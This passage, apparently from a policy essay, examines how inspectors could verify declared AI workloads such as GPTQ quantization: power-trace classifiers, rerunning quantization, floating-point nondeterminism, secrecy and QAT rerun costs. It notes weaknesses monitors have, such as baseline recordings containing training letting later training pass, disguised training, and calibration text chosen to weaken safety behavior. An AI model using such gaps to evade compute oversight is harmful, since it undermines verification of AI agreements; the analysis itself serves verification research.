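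Calibration doesn't clearly fit any of these categories. GPTQ has no backward pass or optimizer update, which suggests that a classifier would label it as inference. But its column-by-column rounding spends much of its time moving data, so it might cause quiet periods like those in training, though once per layer instead of once per update. Its matrix factorizations might also look like scientific computing. Someone would need to record a GPTQ run to find out how a classifier would label it.

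Energy use is also a poor guide. Rahman and Tajdari note that training takes about three times as much energy per token as inference. By the estimate above, GPTQ on OPT-175B performs about four times as many operations per token as a single forward pass, because it runs each block twice and computes the Hessians. An inspector who knew how many tokens a chip had processed and how much energy it had used could easily mistake GPTQ for training, and would have to tell them apart by how much sooner GPTQ stops.

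Another approach is to learn what permitted work looks like and flag everything else. Scher and Thiergart suggested that inspectors with temporary access to an operator's code could record the chips' normal behavior and later compare new readings with it. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested the idea on one H200 with a small language model (168 million parameters). The permitted work was reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle. The system was set up without any examples of training, but it flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained training, including disguised training. As a continuous monitor, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

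Kimpson's most relevant result for calibration came from leaving some permitted work out of the recordings. Without examples of reading prompts, the system flagged every period of prompt reading. With recordings of text generation alone, it signaled an alarm during 99.97% of the idle time. An operator who ran GPTQ in a facility monitored this way would probably set off an alarm too, unless the inspectors had recorded GPTQ runs in advance. This would be inconvenient but manageable, because the operator could declare calibration as a permitted activity and run it while inspectors watched. However, the recordings have to be trustworthy, because when they contained training, the system could miss later training without raising any alarm on permitted work.

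These methods may also eventually stop working. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that they depend on training and inference looking different, and that this difference may shrink as the two converge. TTQ is a small example of this convergence.

### Repeating the quantization

A developer could declare a run as calibration when it was something else. The run's size and power draw might raise suspicion but could not prove what had happened to the weights. For a stronger check, an inspector could use the original weights, calibration text and code to quantize the model again, then compare the resulting integers with those stored in the finished model. If they all match, the declared procedure is enough to explain the finished model.

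An inspector could check GPTQ by adapting a standard proposal for verifying training. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that inspectors rerun randomly chosen parts of a declared program and require its code and data to meet certain constraints. For example, training code should have the structure of gradient descent. For GPTQ, an inspector could require that the code match a standard public version. The inspector could also remove the grid, as described earlier, and check whether the code returns the original weights.

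An inspector could check a GPTQ quantization by repeating it in full. For OPT-175B, this would take another 4.2 hours on one A100 and require no special record of intermediate steps. The inspector could also check a single block by running the calibration text through the released blocks before it and requantizing only that block. Checking half the blocks at random would have a 50% chance of catching a change confined to one block, but there is little reason to check only some of them when the full check takes hours.

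### Why honest copies can differ

The main technical problem is that two runs of the same computation may produce different integers even when nobody cheats. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the sum. In a common 16-bit format, 2,048 + 1 rounds back to 2,048. Adding 1 to 2,048 twice therefore gives 2,048, while adding the two 1s together first gives 2,050. *DiFR* (2025) lists several things that can change this order, including the type of chip, the software version and the number of inputs processed together.

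GPTQ can magnify such differences. If the first weight in the earlier two-weight row were 0.4999, it would round to 0, and the correction would push the second weight from 0.4 to about 0.85, which rounds to 1. If the first weight were 0.5001, it would round to 1, and the correction would push the second weight to about −0.05, which rounds to 0. A difference of 0.0002 in the first weight therefore changes both stored integers. In a real layer, the different corrections spread to thousands of later weights, and the next block then receives slightly different inputs.

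*BitShare* (2026) reports that a difference of less than one part in a million in a layer's Hessian changed 0.16% of that layer's 2-bit integers. The effect is far larger over a whole model. Helcig, Killian and Alistarh (2026), in *SHq*, quantized Qwen3-8B to 3 bits with GPTQ on three types of Nvidia chip, and 42% of the weights differed between types. Halving the number of columns that GPTQ processes at a time changed 41% of the weights, even though it only alters the order of additions. The resulting models were about equally good.

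But on the same type of chip, with the same code and inputs, Helcig and colleagues got exactly the same result each time. One run repeated a week later matched in every weight. The check therefore works if the developer records the chip type, software and settings, and the inspector uses the same ones. Where that isn't possible, *Hawkeye* (2026) can reproduce a chip's matrix multiplications exactly on an ordinary processor, as long as the inspector knows the chip type. This alone would not repeat a whole GPTQ run, which also involves factorizations and other steps.

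If 42% of the integers can differ for innocent reasons, an inspector who allowed for that much difference could miss substantial undeclared changes. The inspector could instead compare the two copies' errors on the calibration text, but similar errors would not prove that nobody had made other changes.

Developers rarely publish the information needed for an exact match. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the most downloaded collections of quantized models in GGUF, a file format popular for running models on personal computers. None recorded everything needed to reproduce its files, and only 19 named the version of the quantization software.

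Files can sometimes be reproduced even when records are missing. Liu and Tsai tried to recreate eight files from four models whose publisher had released most of the inputs. They succeeded with seven after working out two missing details: how many bits the publisher used in each part of the model, and a compiler setting that determines how the chip rounds when it multiplies and adds in one step. They never found the right configuration for the eighth file, which came from an older version of the software.

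These files used a different quantization method from GPTQ, but it also relies on calibration data, which caused a further problem. Liu and Tsai ran the publisher's calibration text through one model themselves, and none of the resulting 186 sets of measurements matched the published ones exactly. The typical difference was only about 0.006%, but using the new measurements changed 141 of the 335 parts of the quantized model. A developer using such a method should therefore keep the measurements as well as the text. With GPTQ, this would mean saving the Hessians, though an inspector would still want to confirm that they came from the declared text.

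Even an exact match proves only that the declared procedure produced the quantized model from the declared inputs. If the original weights came from an illegal training run, a GPTQ copy made as declared would still pass. The calibration text could also have been chosen to weaken a safety behavior, and repeating the run would reproduce that effect without revealing it. Inspectors would therefore need evidence of where the original weights came from, and they might want to test the quantized model's behavior separately.

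### Secrecy, and the cost of repeating QAT

Inspectors need the original weights to repeat a calibration run, and those weights are among a developer's most valuable secrets. This is no obstacle for open models, but a government is very unlikely to give a rival's inspectors the weights of its best model. Scher and Thiergart propose a data center that both sides trust, secure enough for inspectors to rerun work and report the result without leaking anything else. They rate its feasibility as medium and expect it to take one to six years, possibly requiring new chips. Until then, staff who live on site and have little outside contact might provide some of the same protection. GPTQ would suit an early version of such a center because inspectors could rerun it on a single chip, even for a very large model.

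Repeating QAT takes far more compute. Nvidia's QAD run for Dory1.0-4B used 128 chips for 12 hours, or 1,536 chip-hours. That is about 370 times as many as GPTQ needed for OPT-175B, although Dory has a fortieth as many parameters. The chips were of different types, so the comparison is rough. To repeat a run above the reporting threshold, inspectors would need as much compute as the developer used.

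Inspectors would have to rerun short segments instead. Scher and Thiergart want developers to keep a full transcript of training, including the data, settings, random seeds and saved copies of the model. To restart QAT exactly, each saved copy would need to include the master weights and optimizer state, which take up about 840 GB for a 70-billion-parameter model. An inspector would load one copy, repeat the updates up to the next copy and compare the results. Scher and Thiergart estimate that partial rerunning would take one to five years to develop. They are unsure whether inspectors could ever prove that a given transcript was the only one that could have produced the weights.

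Rounding differences are also harder to control in QAT, because they can grow over thousands of updates and the backward pass adds more places for them to arise. Developers can force the chip to add numbers in a fixed order, but this slows training. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) cites a speed loss of up to 37.9% for the backward pass of one widely used component. A developer might accept the slowdown for a run that a treaty requires inspectors to check, but would be unlikely to choose it otherwise.
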